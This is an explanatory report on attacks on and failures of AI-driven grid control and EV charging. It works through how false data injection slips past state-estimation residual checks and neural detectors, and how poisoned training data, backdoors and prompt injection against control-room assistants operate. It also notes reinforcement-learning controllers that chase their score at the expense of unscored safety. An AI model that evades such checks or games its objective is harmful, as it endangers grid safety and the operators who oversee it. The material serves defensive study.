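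In a parliamentary question, *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid* (2025), the Dutch member of the European Parliament Bart Groothuis wrote that six Chinese suppliers control over 219 GW of inverters. He argued that they could shut down Europe's grid, given that Spain's collapsed after losing 2.2 GW. The comparison fails because the Iberian collapse was a voltage cascade, so 2.2 GW is not a general limit on what a grid can lose. Still, 219 GW is more than 70 times the European design loss, so even a small share of it would matter if suppliers could control it with one command. The capacity figure does not show whether they have that access.

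Inverters can also change how much reactive power they supply or absorb. A fleet with the wrong settings could therefore disturb the voltage without changing its total real power output, and a calculation in gigawatts would not reveal the disturbance.

Security researchers have approached the subject by studying the equipment. In PV Tech's *Solar cybersecurity goes ‘mainstream’*, Uri Sadot of SolarPower Europe, who also runs a solar security consultancy, credits the security firm Forescout, along with DNV and DERsec, with showing in 2025 how deeply the grid depends on solar equipment. A flaw in an inverter is evidence that someone could reach that device, but a grid study is needed to establish what happens if many inverters respond at once.

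Centrii, a company that sells cyber risk assessments to energy businesses, published a report called *Gridlock* in August 2026. According to Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026), Centrii estimates that compromising 5.4% of the Texas battery fleet, around 1,500 units, could destabilise the state's grid. Its figure for the United Kingdom is 29%, or around 400 units. Centrii also ran 10,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs and estimated a 92% probability of a major attack on batteries within five years.

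These are a vendor's estimates, and the Texas figure looks low. For 5.4% of the fleet to match the state's 2.7 GW reserve, the whole fleet would need a capacity of 50 GW, or 25 GW if every compromised battery went from full discharge to full charge. A smaller share might be enough, however, because batteries supply part of the fast reserve and Centrii's scenario includes delaying their response to grid signals. An attack could therefore create an imbalance and weaken the defence against it at the same time. How much that lowers the threshold depends on how much reserve the affected batteries were providing, which cannot be calculated from a percentage of units. The 92% deserves even less weight, because repeating a simulation 10,000 times shows how the result varies with the assumptions but does not make the assumed rate of attacks more accurate.

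### How many devices could really switch together

Most of these studies assume the attacker already controls the devices. Acharya, Dvorkin and Karri (2019), in *Public Plug-in Electric Vehicles + Grid Data*, asked what an outsider could achieve with public charging stations and published information. They collected data on 319 public stations in Manhattan and combined it with a simplified eight-node model of the local grid.

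Acharya and colleagues studied an attack that makes demand rise and fall in step with the grid's own oscillations. Each change can add to the oscillations, as small pushes do on a playground swing, until generators disconnect. This can take less power than a single large jump in demand. The researchers concluded that the attack was not possible with the number of electric cars at the time but would become practical as the number grew. Average demand from all the charging stations peaked at about 600 kW, less than a four-thousandth of the 2.8 GW in the charger example.

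Home charging fleets are now much larger. Kraken's 1.7 GW would move the frequency of the 30 GW example system at about 0.35 Hz per second if every device switched at once. They could not all do so, because a car must be plugged in and idle to add demand, or already charging to remove it. If one car in four is plugged in and idle, a jump of 2.8 GW requires access to 1.6 million chargers. A shared schedule can raise that share considerably, because cars that plug in at 6 p.m. and wait for cheap power after midnight are all idle during the evening peak.

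The devices must also respond at nearly the same time. Shekari and colleagues found that ordinary network delays made little difference to their results, so spreading the responses over a fraction of a second doesn't protect the grid, but spreading them over minutes does. If the 2.8 GW arrived evenly over two minutes, roughly the response time in NESO's home-charger trial, demand would grow by about 23 MW per second, and the frequency would at first fall slowly enough for reserves to keep up. Random start delays and ramp limits built into chargers rely on this effect. They don't reduce the amount of reserve required, because the full 2.8 GW would still have arrived by the end of the two minutes.

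## How false data misleads the AI that allocates resources

An attacker can make a fleet of charging cars overload the grid without breaking into a charger, by falsifying the measurements that the scheduling software uses. The software then issues harmful commands through its normal channels, with valid signatures.

Take an invented substation that feeds two lines. Line A carries 30 MW and line B carries 50 MW, and line B overheats above 60 MW. An attacker alters the data so that line B appears to carry 20 MW less than it does. The error then passes through the control software:

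1. State estimation puts the load on line B at 30 MW.
2. The forecast starts from the present load, so it is about 20 MW too low for the next few hours.
3. The optimiser finds 30 MW of room on line B, where there is really 10 MW, and schedules 25 MW of car charging there.
4. The cars obey the command. Line B now carries 75 MW, a quarter above its limit, while the control room's screen shows 55 MW.

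Other false inputs waste money instead. Zografopoulos and colleagues point out that if a line's reported capacity is too low, the optimiser avoids nonexistent congestion by using more expensive power stations, which raises local prices.

False battery readings can disrupt recovery from a power cut. Suppose an operator plans to supply a district from 10,000 parked cars with 60 kWh batteries. The cars report 360 MWh in total but hold only 240 MWh. At 60 MW, the planned six hours of supply runs out after four. Zografopoulos and colleagues define a "decision integrity gap" as the difference between reported and true energy, as a share of total capacity. Here the gap is 20%. They propose blocking recovery actions when the gap is too large. But the operator doesn't know the true energy, so someone has to estimate the gap from other evidence, such as a separate record of how much each battery has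 charged and discharged.

### How false readings pass the standard check

Control-room software does test its data. Let x be the unknown state of the grid (here, the loads on lines A and B), z the list of meter readings and e the small errors of the meters. In the simplified linear model that engineers often use,

z = Hx + e,

where the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. The substation has a meter on each line and one for the total, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

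With three meters and two unknowns, an estimate rarely fits every reading exactly. The software picks the estimate x̂ that fits best, which for equally accurate meters means the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from the readings. The remaining mismatch, z − Hx̂, is the residual. If its length exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data. For example, if the threshold is 1 MW and the meters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 MW, untampered readings will cause a false alarm about 5% of the time.

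Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can get past this check. To shift the estimate by an amount c, the attacker adds a = Hc to the readings. The best-fitting estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the residual of the honest readings. To make line B look 20 MW lighter, c is (0, −20) and Hc is (0, −20, −20), so the attacker must lower the total by the same amount as line B.

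| Readings (MW) | Line A | Line B | Total | Estimate for line B | Residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 29.8 | 49.8 | 80.2 | 50.0 | 0.35 | No |
| Line B lowered alone | 29.8 | 29.8 | 80.2 | 36.7 | 11.9 | Yes |
| Line B and total lowered | 29.8 | 29.8 | 60.2 | 30.0 | 0.35 | No |
| Load moved from B to A | 49.8 | 29.8 | 80.2 | 30.0 | 0.35 | No |

The check detects contradictions between readings, so it misses false readings that are consistent with each other. Lowering the threshold would not help, because these false readings pass any threshold that genuine readings pass.

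Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on standard test grids. On the largest, with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, an attacker in most cases needed to compromise 10 meters to shift one chosen part of the grid's estimated state by a chosen amount.

Real grids are not linear, but Zografopoulos and colleagues show that the same cancellation works with a nonlinear function h(x) in place of Hx, if the attacker adds h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings. That difference depends on x̂, so the attacker needs to know the grid's current state as well as the network model, whereas the model alone is enough in the linear case.

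### Which meters to protect

An attacker cannot alter a protected meter, so a must be zero there. If the substation operator protects only the meter for the total, the two parts of c must add up to zero. That still allows the attack in the last row of the table, which makes 20 MW on line B appear to be on line A. If the operator also protects the meter on line A, both parts of c must be zero, so no undetectable attack remains even if the meter on line B is unprotected.

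In general, the operator must protect enough meters to determine the grid's whole state from those meters alone. This takes at least as many meters as there are unknowns, counting meters that duplicate each other only once. The 300-node grid has about 300 unknowns in the linear model, so its operator would have to protect at least 27% of the meters, which is still a large programme of work.

Small false readings can still get through because the check tolerates normal measurement errors. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) extended the attack to exploit this tolerance. With the readings for line A and the total protected, an attacker could lower the reading for line B by about 1.1 MW without triggering the alarm, which would shift the estimate by about 0.75 MW. An ordinary safety margin on a 60 MW line can absorb an error of that size.

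### How realistic the attack is

The 2011 article describes several obstacles to the attack. The attacker needs the current layout of the grid, which changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only in well-guarded control centres. Many meters are inside protected substations, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. Liu and colleagues also expect attacks based on the linear model to have less effect on large grids, because the model is less accurate there.

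Later research has tried to reduce what the attacker must know. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) cites several papers on attackers with incomplete network information, and *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) extends this to the nonlinear model. Keeping the network model secret is therefore a weaker defence than it seemed in 2011. It is harder for an attacker to do without access to the meters, because the attack requires changing their readings.

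Documented cases of false data injection against state estimation are scarce. The real incidents that Zografopoulos and colleagues list include the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid and ransomware at utilities, but no attacks of this kind. One possible reason is that an intruder who can rewrite readings from many substations may also be able to open breakers directly, which is simpler. Another is that a successful attack would be hard to recognise afterwards. False data would suit an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, for example to profit from electricity prices, and the 2021 survey cites work on such attacks.

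### Forecasts and detectors that learn from data

A learned forecast combines many inputs, such as temperatures and past loads. Random errors in these inputs mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose errors that add up. Suppose a demand forecast has 100 inputs, and a small error in any one of them changes the forecast by 10 MW. If each error is equally likely to push the forecast up or down, the forecast is typically wrong by about 100 MW (10 × √100). If an attacker makes every error push it down, the forecast is 1,000 MW too low, although no single input looks more suspicious than it would with random errors. Machine-learning researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial.

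These numbers are invented to show the mechanism. Zografopoulos and colleagues list incorrect generation schedules and reserve plans as consequences of an attack on forecasting, but do not estimate their size. The attacker also has to know which way each input moves the result. Thapa and colleagues explain that someone who can query a model often enough may be able to build a working copy and study that instead. This is more plausible for a forecast sold as an online service than for one that runs only inside a control room.

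The evidence is better for neural networks that detect false data. Researchers train these networks to catch attacks that pass the residual check, but the networks are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Zografopoulos and colleagues reproduce a 2025 comparison by Chen, Xu, Zheng and Lakshminarayana, who applied a standard method for fooling image classifiers to one of these detectors. With images, a stronger alteration soon fooled the classifier while barely changing the picture. With grid data, the attack's success rate stayed low and the residual grew steadily, so the residual check caught the attack before the neural network failed. The residual grew because grid readings have to obey the laws of circuits, and alterations that ignore those laws make the readings inconsistent with each other.

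Attackers can take the physics into account. Researchers have adapted a more powerful method, which starts with false data that pass the residual check and adjusts them until they also pass the neural detector. The adjustments tend to weaken the original attack, and attacks that evade the detector more often lose more of their intended effect. The method assumes that the attacker knows both the measurement model and the detector. This is a strong assumption, but Zografopoulos and colleagues argue that an intruder has plenty of time to study a detector in continuous use.

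A common defence is to train the detector on examples of adversarial inputs. This works against known attacks, but the detector then stays the same, so a patient attacker can look for new ones. Zografopoulos and colleagues prefer moving target defence, in which the operator keeps changing what the attacker has learned. For example, the operator can slightly adjust the electrical properties of some lines. This changes H, so false data calculated from the old H leave a residual. The method can help in a meshed grid, where power divides between parallel lines according to their properties, but not in the two-line substation, where H only expresses that A and B add up to the total. The operator can also run several different detectors and take a majority vote, because an input designed to fool one often fails against another. Using both methods allows smaller changes to the lines, which lowers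 the cost.

#### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter a model's training data does not need access to the meters later. Thapa and colleagues describe backdoors, in which false training examples teach a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The model passes its tests if the test data does not contain the trigger. Thapa and colleagues treat backdoors as a general machine-learning risk that also applies to grid AI, and do not estimate their effect on a grid.

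False readings can also poison a model indirectly, through its training data. If a detector learns what is normal from last year's records and those records contain an unnoticed attack, it learns to accept that attack. Operators have to retrain models as the grid changes, so attackers get repeated opportunities to do this. Testing each new version of the model against an older, verified set of records would reveal some of these changes, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from those records.

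### Documents that mislead control-room assistants

A language model receives its instructions and its source material as text in the same input, and it may not keep them apart. A sentence hidden in a maintenance ticket can therefore act as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. A corrupted document can also do harm without containing any instruction. If someone changes the limit of power line B in a manual from 60 to 80 MW, an assistant that consults the manual will report that 75 MW is safe. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would not catch the change.

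Thapa and colleagues, whose framework mostly concerns large general-purpose models, describe a hypothetical attack on a power transmission company. The company buys an AI assistant to help with faults, maintenance planning and operating decisions. The assistant draws on manuals, tickets, grid layout notes, suppliers' notices and internal procedures. During a stressful period, an attacker corrupts one of these sources or a model update, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired control-room operator with little time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The action strains neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the same wrong information, which delays the recovery.

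They use the scenario to explain five dimensions of risk. They also reviewed 226 publications and counted how many relate to each dimension, counting some more than once.

| Risk dimension | What it covers | In the scenario | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What AI newly allows attackers and defenders to do | AI helps the attacker tailor the deception | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | Ways in through data, models and suppliers | The attacker corrupts a document source or update | 65 |
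| Cross-system propagation | How a failure spreads to other systems | Other tools reuse the wrong information | 23 |
| Control authority | Who or what really decides | The operator accepts advice without time to check it | 40 |
| Response capacity | Whether an organisation can detect, contain and recover | Nobody is sure whether the supplier or the operator must act | 35 |

The framework is useful because a conventional label such as "prompt injection" describes only how an attack enters a system, while the size of the damage depends more on what happens afterwards. Thapa and colleagues therefore suggest judging defences by the time between the first unsafe output and its containment, as well as by a detector's accuracy. However, they wrote the scenario to fit the framework, so it cannot be used to test it. The publication counts show which problems researchers have studied, not how often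 each one occurs. There is least evidence on how AI failures spread between systems, which is how one bad recommendation would become a large outage.

When an AI assistant can use other software, a malicious tool can also give it false information, which the assistant then uses in later steps. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) describe this risk in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to outside tools and data. Their survey includes a 2025 case from outside the power sector, in which an update made one such tool secretly copy every email it handled to an attacker.

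Human approval is a weaker safeguard if the approver sees only what the assistant presents. Hatami and colleagues warn that attackers can also fake supporting evidence, such as a colleague's voice or a camera image. An operator who checks line B's limit in a separate, protected database has a real chance of catching the error.

### Which defence answers which attack

| Defence | Attack it answers | What it misses |
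|---|---|---|
| Physical consistency checks | Altered readings that contradict one another | False readings that fit together |
| Independent sensors | False readings that fit together | Errors in something the sensors share |
| Authenticated data | Readings altered on their way to the control room | False readings from a compromised meter |
| Provenance records | Models, training data or manuals that someone has replaced or altered | Errors that the rightful author put in |

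Extra sensors help most where the existing ones have no backup. If the substation had no meter for the total, two readings would determine two unknowns, so the residual would always be zero and any false reading would pass. Liu and colleagues cite work that uses phasor measurement units, precise sensors synchronised by satellite, to supply this backup. But many sensors then depend on the same satellite signal. Zografopoulos and colleagues report laboratory experiments in which a forged time signal corrupted the measurements and the controls that relied on them. A sensor with a different clock, supplier and data link gives better protection than a second sensor of the same kind.

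Existing standards such as IEC 62351 cover authentication, encryption and data integrity in power-system communication. Zografopoulos and colleagues observe that the adoption of such security extensions lags behind the installation of equipment. They also propose homomorphic encryption, which lets grid companies calculate with one another's data without reading them. This protects confidentiality but does not detect data that were false before they were encrypted.

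Provenance records show where a model or document came from and who has changed it since. In the scenario, they could reveal that someone had altered the manual if the assistant checks them before using the text. Thapa and colleagues stress that these records do not prove that a model behaves safely, so operators still need to test the model and be able to return quickly to an earlier version.

Robust optimisation limits the damage from false data that pass every check. The optimiser assumes that each input may be wrong by a set amount and plans for the worst case. If it allows for an error of 5 MW on line B, it treats the false reading of 30 MW as 35 MW and still schedules 25 MW of charging, which raises the line's actual load to 75 MW. An allowance of 20 MW would prevent the overload, but it would leave no room for charging on line B when the readings are accurate.

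Many checks are also too slow for the fastest controls. A recorded voice command can be authenticated by comparing the mains hum in the recording with the grid's actual frequency at the time, but this takes 15 to 20 seconds of sound. A protective relay that Hatami and colleagues use as an example works in cycles of 4 milliseconds, so it would complete at least 3,750 cycles in that time. They conclude that safety-critical equipment should not rely on detection alone and needs fixed limits on commands that hold even when the data are false.

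## How AI control fails without an attacker

A fleet of car chargers can disturb the grid even when nobody has tampered with a device or a reading. Suppose a tariff becomes cheap at midnight and all 400,000 chargers from the earlier example start at once. Demand then jumps by 2.8 GW, just as it would in an attack. Each car's software has correctly chosen the cheapest hour for its owner, but it doesn't account for the other cars or the local transformer.

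### New peaks in the cheap hours

*Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews 38 simulations and six field studies of charging that follows electricity prices. Almost all found a new peak in demand. Simulations by Wu and colleagues for South Australia show how this happens. A fleet of 1,000 cars that started charging on arrival had a peak demand of 871 kW, because drivers came home at different times. When timers delayed charging until the cheap period began at about 1 a.m., the peak rose to 3,688 kW.

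Bailey and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 202 car owners in Alberta in 2023. They paid one group 3.5 cents per kWh for charging at home in off-peak hours, then calculated the load on hypothetical transformers that each served ten cars. Off-peak overloads rose by 133%, and total overloads more than doubled. In a Dutch trial with 600 households, Van Montfoort and colleagues tested a surcharge on heavy consumption between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m. Households moved their charging to after 2 a.m., and in groups of ten households the new overloads outweighed the relief earlier in the night.

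The field studies measured the load on local equipment, not the frequency of the whole grid. They confirm that charging synchronises, but do not show that a tariff has ever caused a dangerous sudden change in national demand.

Hirth argues that most simulations exaggerate the problem, because 34 of the 38 assume that charging has no effect on the price. In reality, millions of cars charging in the cheapest hour make that hour more expensive. Let R be the residual load in GW, which is roughly national demand minus wind and solar output. Hirth models the wholesale price in euros per MWh as

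p = aR³ + ε,

where ε is the part of the price that R does not explain. German prices in 2025 give a = 0.0018. If R is 30 GW and ε is zero, the price is about €49. An extra 2.8 GW of charging raises it to about €64, and another hour may then be cheaper.

In Hirth's simulation of 100 households, half had a car that charged and discharged according to the price. The local peak rose by 260% more than the growth in consumption would explain when prices were fixed, and by 5% more when prices responded to charging.

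That result depends on cars being spread evenly across the country. If the national fleet is only a quarter of the assumed size but one street has as many cars as before, the street's peak still rises by 78%, because its cars are too few to affect the national price. The result also depends on electricity retailers anticipating how their customers' cars will respond, and Hirth concedes that anecdotal evidence suggests they do not. Lilienkamp and colleagues also modelled the price response and still found that German cars could add as much as 40 GW in single hours.

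Hirth's simulation uses time steps of an hour, or 15 minutes in one variant, so it cannot show what happens in the first seconds of a cheap period. Higher prices reduce the number of cars charging in the same hour, but the remaining cars may still start in the same second.

### Fast optimisers that miss the limits

Grid operators plan the output of power stations by solving a problem called optimal power flow, which is to find the cheapest output that meets demand and keeps every line and voltage within its limits. The full alternating-current version takes a long time to solve on a large grid, so researchers train neural networks on solved examples to estimate the answer almost at once.

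A nearly correct estimate can still break a limit, because the cheapest solution often runs some equipment at its limit. In the earlier substation example, line B overheats above 60 MW, and the cheapest plan might load it to exactly 60 MW. A neural network whose errors are equally likely to be high or low will then overload the line in about half its answers, however small the errors are. The requirement that supply equal demand is stricter, because an error in either direction violates it.

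*Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) tests neural networks that approximate AC optimal power flow on many equivalent descriptions of the same grid problems. No prediction from any version of any model met the feasibility tolerances. Training on more varied descriptions made the violations smaller but did not remove them.

This is less serious than it sounds, because the tolerance was about 100 watts (one millionth of the paper's unit of power), and no operator would notice a violation of that size. Operators need to know how large the violations can get, and an average over test cases may hide a rare, serious one. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) therefore calculates guaranteed bounds on the worst violations and penalises those violations during training. An operator can also check the network's answer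 with a conventional power-flow calculation before using it, although this takes up some of the time the network saves.

### Controllers that fail in rare conditions

A controller trained by reinforcement learning maximises a score, and it may do so at the expense of anything the score omits. For example, if the score rewards only keeping lines below their limits, the controller has no incentive to keep spare capacity for the next fault. Similarly, the German line-switching software did not count the effort of coordinating its proposals.

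The best public evidence on learned controllers comes from the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, in which programs operate a simulated grid and try to prevent a blackout. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes a competition in which programs earned points for running the grid and for warning a human operator at the right time. The two best programs each avoided a blackout in 16 of 24 scenarios.

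Rare combinations of faults and high demand are difficult for a controller because it encounters few of them in training. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that adding a simulated opponent during training made controllers more robust and raised their scores. This training covers only the disturbances the opponent can produce.

#### When the grid changes

A model can also become less accurate without any change to its software, because the grid no longer resembles its training data. Engineers call this model drift. A demand forecast trained on last year's evenings would predict that the 400,000 cars start charging at about six o'clock. If a new tariff shifts charging to midnight, the forecast is too high at six and too low at midnight, and the operator holds reserve at the wrong time.

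New lines and substations cause the same problem for neural networks that estimate power flows. *LUMINA* (2026) therefore tests them both on grid layouts from the training data and on new ones. There is much less evidence on drift in working control rooms. CISA and ASD's ACSC list drift among the risks of AI in operational technology and advise operators to keep monitoring their models.

### Language models on grid tasks

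Researchers published several tests of language models on simulated grids in 2026. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) put 200 questions to ten models without access to tools. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models grids with too little reactive power to support the voltage, so the power-flow calculation found no solution. The models had to adjust generators, transformers and other equipment until it found one.

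In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the 20 most severe of 1,035 possible double line failures using at most 80 checks. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) includes a test of an agent that tries to repair breaches of grid limits.

| Task | Source | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions without tools | Chowdhury and colleagues | Ten models: 39% correct overall, 22% on checking operating limits | Best model, GPT-5.4: 73.5% and 62.5% |
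| Restore a power-flow solution on an 89-node grid | Mansutti and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, using a simulator: 100% each | Without the simulator: 83%, 50% and 48% |
| Find the 20 worst double failures | Mylonas and colleagues | GPT-5.5: 30% | Ranking lines by load: 52%; random choice: 8% |
| Repair breaches of grid limits | *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* | 17 of 39 cases repaired; breaches fell from 497 to 237 | 62% repaired on a 14-node grid, 23% on a 57-node grid |

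Access to reliable tools and data explains much of the variation. When Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 verified data on how a network was connected, its score on questions about connections rose from 70% to 97.5%. The 39% average also includes several small models.

In one category, the ten models answered 78% of the answerable questions correctly but recognised only 41% of the questions that lacked essential information. Answering an unanswerable question could be the more dangerous error in a control room, because an operator dealing with a fault often has incomplete information and may receive a confident answer anyway.

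Mansutti and colleagues counted a case as solved even if some voltages ended up outside their normal range, which they reported separately. Each model attempted each of the 46 cases only once, so even a 100% score is compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%, if those cases are a fair sample. Dividing the work among several agents did not reliably help. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 63% of cases as a single agent but 15% as a group, and many of its failures came from not giving its answer in the required format.

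CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote in 2025 that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The newer results weaken one reason for that view, since a model that can use a simulator no longer has to do the arithmetic itself. But those results come from small test grids, and a failure rate of even 1% would be far too high for decisions that protect people or equipment.

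### Operators who stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's advice without checking it enough. A more accurate system can make this worse. Suppose a control-room assistant makes 20 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. An error occurs about every 50 days. If five shift teams share the work equally, each team encounters one about every 250 days, so staff get almost no practice at spotting errors, and checking seems like wasted effort.

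A check is also of little use if the operator cannot tell why the system recommends an action. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) treats interpretability as a separate problem from performance, because a controller can do well on a benchmark without giving advice that a person can audit. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that frequent false alarms also distract operators and can lead to further human error.

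Staff who rely on automation may also lose the skill to run equipment by hand. They would need it most during a serious failure, such as a black start with broken data links, when the AI may be unavailable. The agencies recommend that staff keep practising and learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or machine vibration.

The size of both effects in grid control rooms is unknown because measurements are lacking. The 2021 competition offers some evidence on whether a program can warn a person in time. The best program gave a valid warning in five of the eight scenarios it failed, and the second-best did so in four of eight. In the other cases, an operator who relied on the warning would have had no proper chance to take over.

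### One model in many control rooms

When many operators use the same model, one error can affect all of them. Suppose ten companies each forecast demand with a typical error of 100 MW. If their errors are independent, the typical error in the total is about 316 MW (100 × √10). If all ten use one model and it makes the same 100 MW error for each, the total error is 1,000 MW. A reserve sized for independent errors would be too small to cover this.

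An update to a shared model can introduce the same fault on the same day at every company that uses the model. Thapa and colleagues add that a map of physical connections does not show these links, since two companies can share a model without sharing a power line. A regulator looking for common-mode failures would therefore need to know which models, data services and cloud providers each company uses.

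Buying different models may prevent fewer failures than expected. In the 2021 competition, the two best programs came from different teams, but each failed eight of the 24 scenarios, and seven of those were the same. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared about 2.7 on average (8 × 8 / 24). Some scenarios may have been too hard for any controller, or the teams' methods may have had the same weakness. Switching to the second-best program whenever the best one failed could have prevented at most one of the eight blackouts.

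### Measured benefits and simpler alternatives

Automated control can also relieve the grid when it takes local limits into account. Brinkel and colleagues tested this at public charging stations on five local grids in Utrecht, using software that planned charging around wholesale prices and a surcharge based on transformer load. Transformers were congested about 1.3% of the time, down from about 1.6% with uncontrolled charging, a 21% reduction. In the Alberta trial, managed charging halved the number of overloads, although offering cheap hours alone had more than doubled it.

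The benefits for transmission grids have so far been shown only in simulation. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports that a learned controller kept its test grid running for nearly the whole day in every month, while the same grid without intervention sometimes collapsed within hours. Doing nothing is a weak comparison, since a real grid has operators and automatic protection. For forecasting, the main figure comes from Quartz Solar's developer, which claims that the tool halved large errors. None of these results shows that AI has shortened real power cuts.

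Simple methods often achieve much of what AI does. Jones and colleagues simulated ten local grids in the United States and found that cars raised the residential peak by 20% when they started charging as soon as the cheap period began. Starting each car at a random time lowered the peak by 5%, with no learning or forecasting. Ranking power lines by their present load also beat GPT-5.5 at finding dangerous double failures, and its results varied much less between operating conditions.

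In a more even comparison, Chowdhury and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 where to connect up to three small generators on a local grid. It found the best locations in 20% of cases on its own, and in 70% when it could test its proposals with a power-flow program over five rounds, which typically took more than seven minutes. A fixed rule using the same program took about 0.02 seconds and found the best locations in 55% of cases, although its choices were on average further from the best. Ordinary software had already found the correct answers by trying every option, at most 2,278 per case. AI has more to offer when there are far too many combinations to try them all, as with switching decisions on a whole transmission grid.

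## How connected vehicles and chargers can be compromised

To make thousands of chargers or cars act together, an attacker must first gain control of them, either one at a time or through a service that commands them all. A car has several external connections, which give control over different functions.

### What each connection can command

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, which exchange messages over internal networks. On the most common type, the CAN bus, a message carries no proof of who sent it, so a brake controller cannot distinguish a genuine command from one sent by a compromised radio. Manufacturers therefore usually separate the units that have outside connections from those that steer and brake, using a gateway that passes only approved messages.

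A car's telematics unit connects it to the manufacturer's cloud over the mobile network. A phone app usually sends commands to the car through that cloud.

| Connection | What it can typically command | What separates it from steering and brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's cloud and phone app | Unlock, locate or start the car; schedule charging | The car accepts only a fixed list of remote commands |
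| Telematics unit | Passes on cloud commands; makes emergency calls | The gateway |
| Over-the-air update | Replace software, in some cars including that of the brakes | A digital signature that the car checks before installing |
| Charging cable | Start, stop and limit charging; arrange payment | A separate charging controller and the gateway |
| Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio | Warn of a hazard or a braking car ahead | The receiving car's software, which decides how to respond |

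Software updates have the widest reach. In 2018 Consumer Reports measured a Tesla Model 3 stopping from 60 miles per hour in 152 feet. Tesla then changed the braking software remotely, and the same car stopped in 133 feet. Anyone who controls the update channel could make the brakes worse. Requiring signed updates keeps outsiders from installing their own, but it doesn't protect against the manufacturer or a thief who has its signing key. Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, examined this kind of access in Chinese-built buses in 2025.

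### From one Jeep to a whole fleet

Miller and Valasek showed in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015) that the separation between a car's entertainment unit and its driving controls can fail. They reached a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment unit over the mobile network. The chip between that unit and the driving controls accepted new software without checking a signature, so they could make it send messages of their choice to the controls. While a journalist drove the car on a motorway, they cut the engine's power to the wheels. They could also disable the brakes at low speed and turn the steering wheel when the car was in reverse. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the mobile operator blocked the route the researchers had used.

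Later researchers found it easier to attack cars through the manufacturers' websites. *Hacking Kia* (2024) describes flaws in a web portal for Kia dealers. Using only a car's number plate, Curry and three colleagues could locate, unlock and start most Kias built after 2013 within about 30 seconds. In *Hacking Subaru* (2025), Curry and Shah used an employee portal to gain similar control of Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan, and to retrieve a year of each car's location history. Both companies fixed the flaws after the researchers reported them.

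The Kia and Subaru portals did not give control of steering or brakes, so the results are less alarming in that respect than the Jeep demonstration, but they required no flaw in any car. The cars carried out genuine commands from the genuine server, which had failed to check whether the sender was authorized, and a gateway in the car cannot correct that mistake.

If tampering with a car by hand takes ten minutes, one person could alter about 50 cars in an eight-hour day. A fleet service, however, can send a command to 400,000 cars at once. If that command starts or stops charging, it causes the sudden change in demand calculated earlier for 400,000 chargers.

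Limiting how many cars each account can command per hour would reduce this difference. A dealer rarely needs to command more than a few cars a day. If the server allowed each account 100 cars an hour, an intruder with one stolen account would need 4,000 hours, or more than five months, to reach all 400,000. Manufacturers can also release updates in stages, which protects against mistakes as well as attacks. In November 2023, the carmaker Rivian sent out an update with the wrong security certificates, which disabled the screens in some cars. Rivian stopped the release before it reached the whole fleet.

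### What protects a charging session

Two protocols carry most of the data at a public charger. ISO 15118 governs communication between the car and the charger, and the Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP) links the charger to its operator's cloud. Many home chargers send the car a simpler electrical signal that only indicates the available current and has no security features.

ISO 15118 can identify the driver's account without a card or an app, a feature called Plug and Charge. It relies on certificates. A certificate is a file in which a trusted organisation confirms, with its digital signature, that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular device or customer. A session works as follows:

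1. The charger sends its certificate. The car checks that the certificate has not expired and that its chain of signatures leads back to an organisation the car already trusts.
2. The car and charger set up an encrypted connection using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the method that also protects websites.
3. The car sends its own contract certificate and signs a random number from the charger. Only the holder of the matching private key can produce that signature.
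4. The operator confirms that the contract is valid, and charging starts.

The 2014 version of the standard, ISO 15118-2, requires TLS for Plug and Charge but leaves it optional when the driver pays another way. The 2022 version, ISO 15118-20, requires TLS for every session and makes the car and charger prove their identities to each other.

OCPP gives more control over the charger, because the operator uses it to start and stop sessions, set power limits and install new software. Version 1.6 left security largely optional. Version 2.0.1 has three security levels. The strictest requires certificates from both the charger and the cloud, while the weakest sends data unencrypted and is meant only for private networks.

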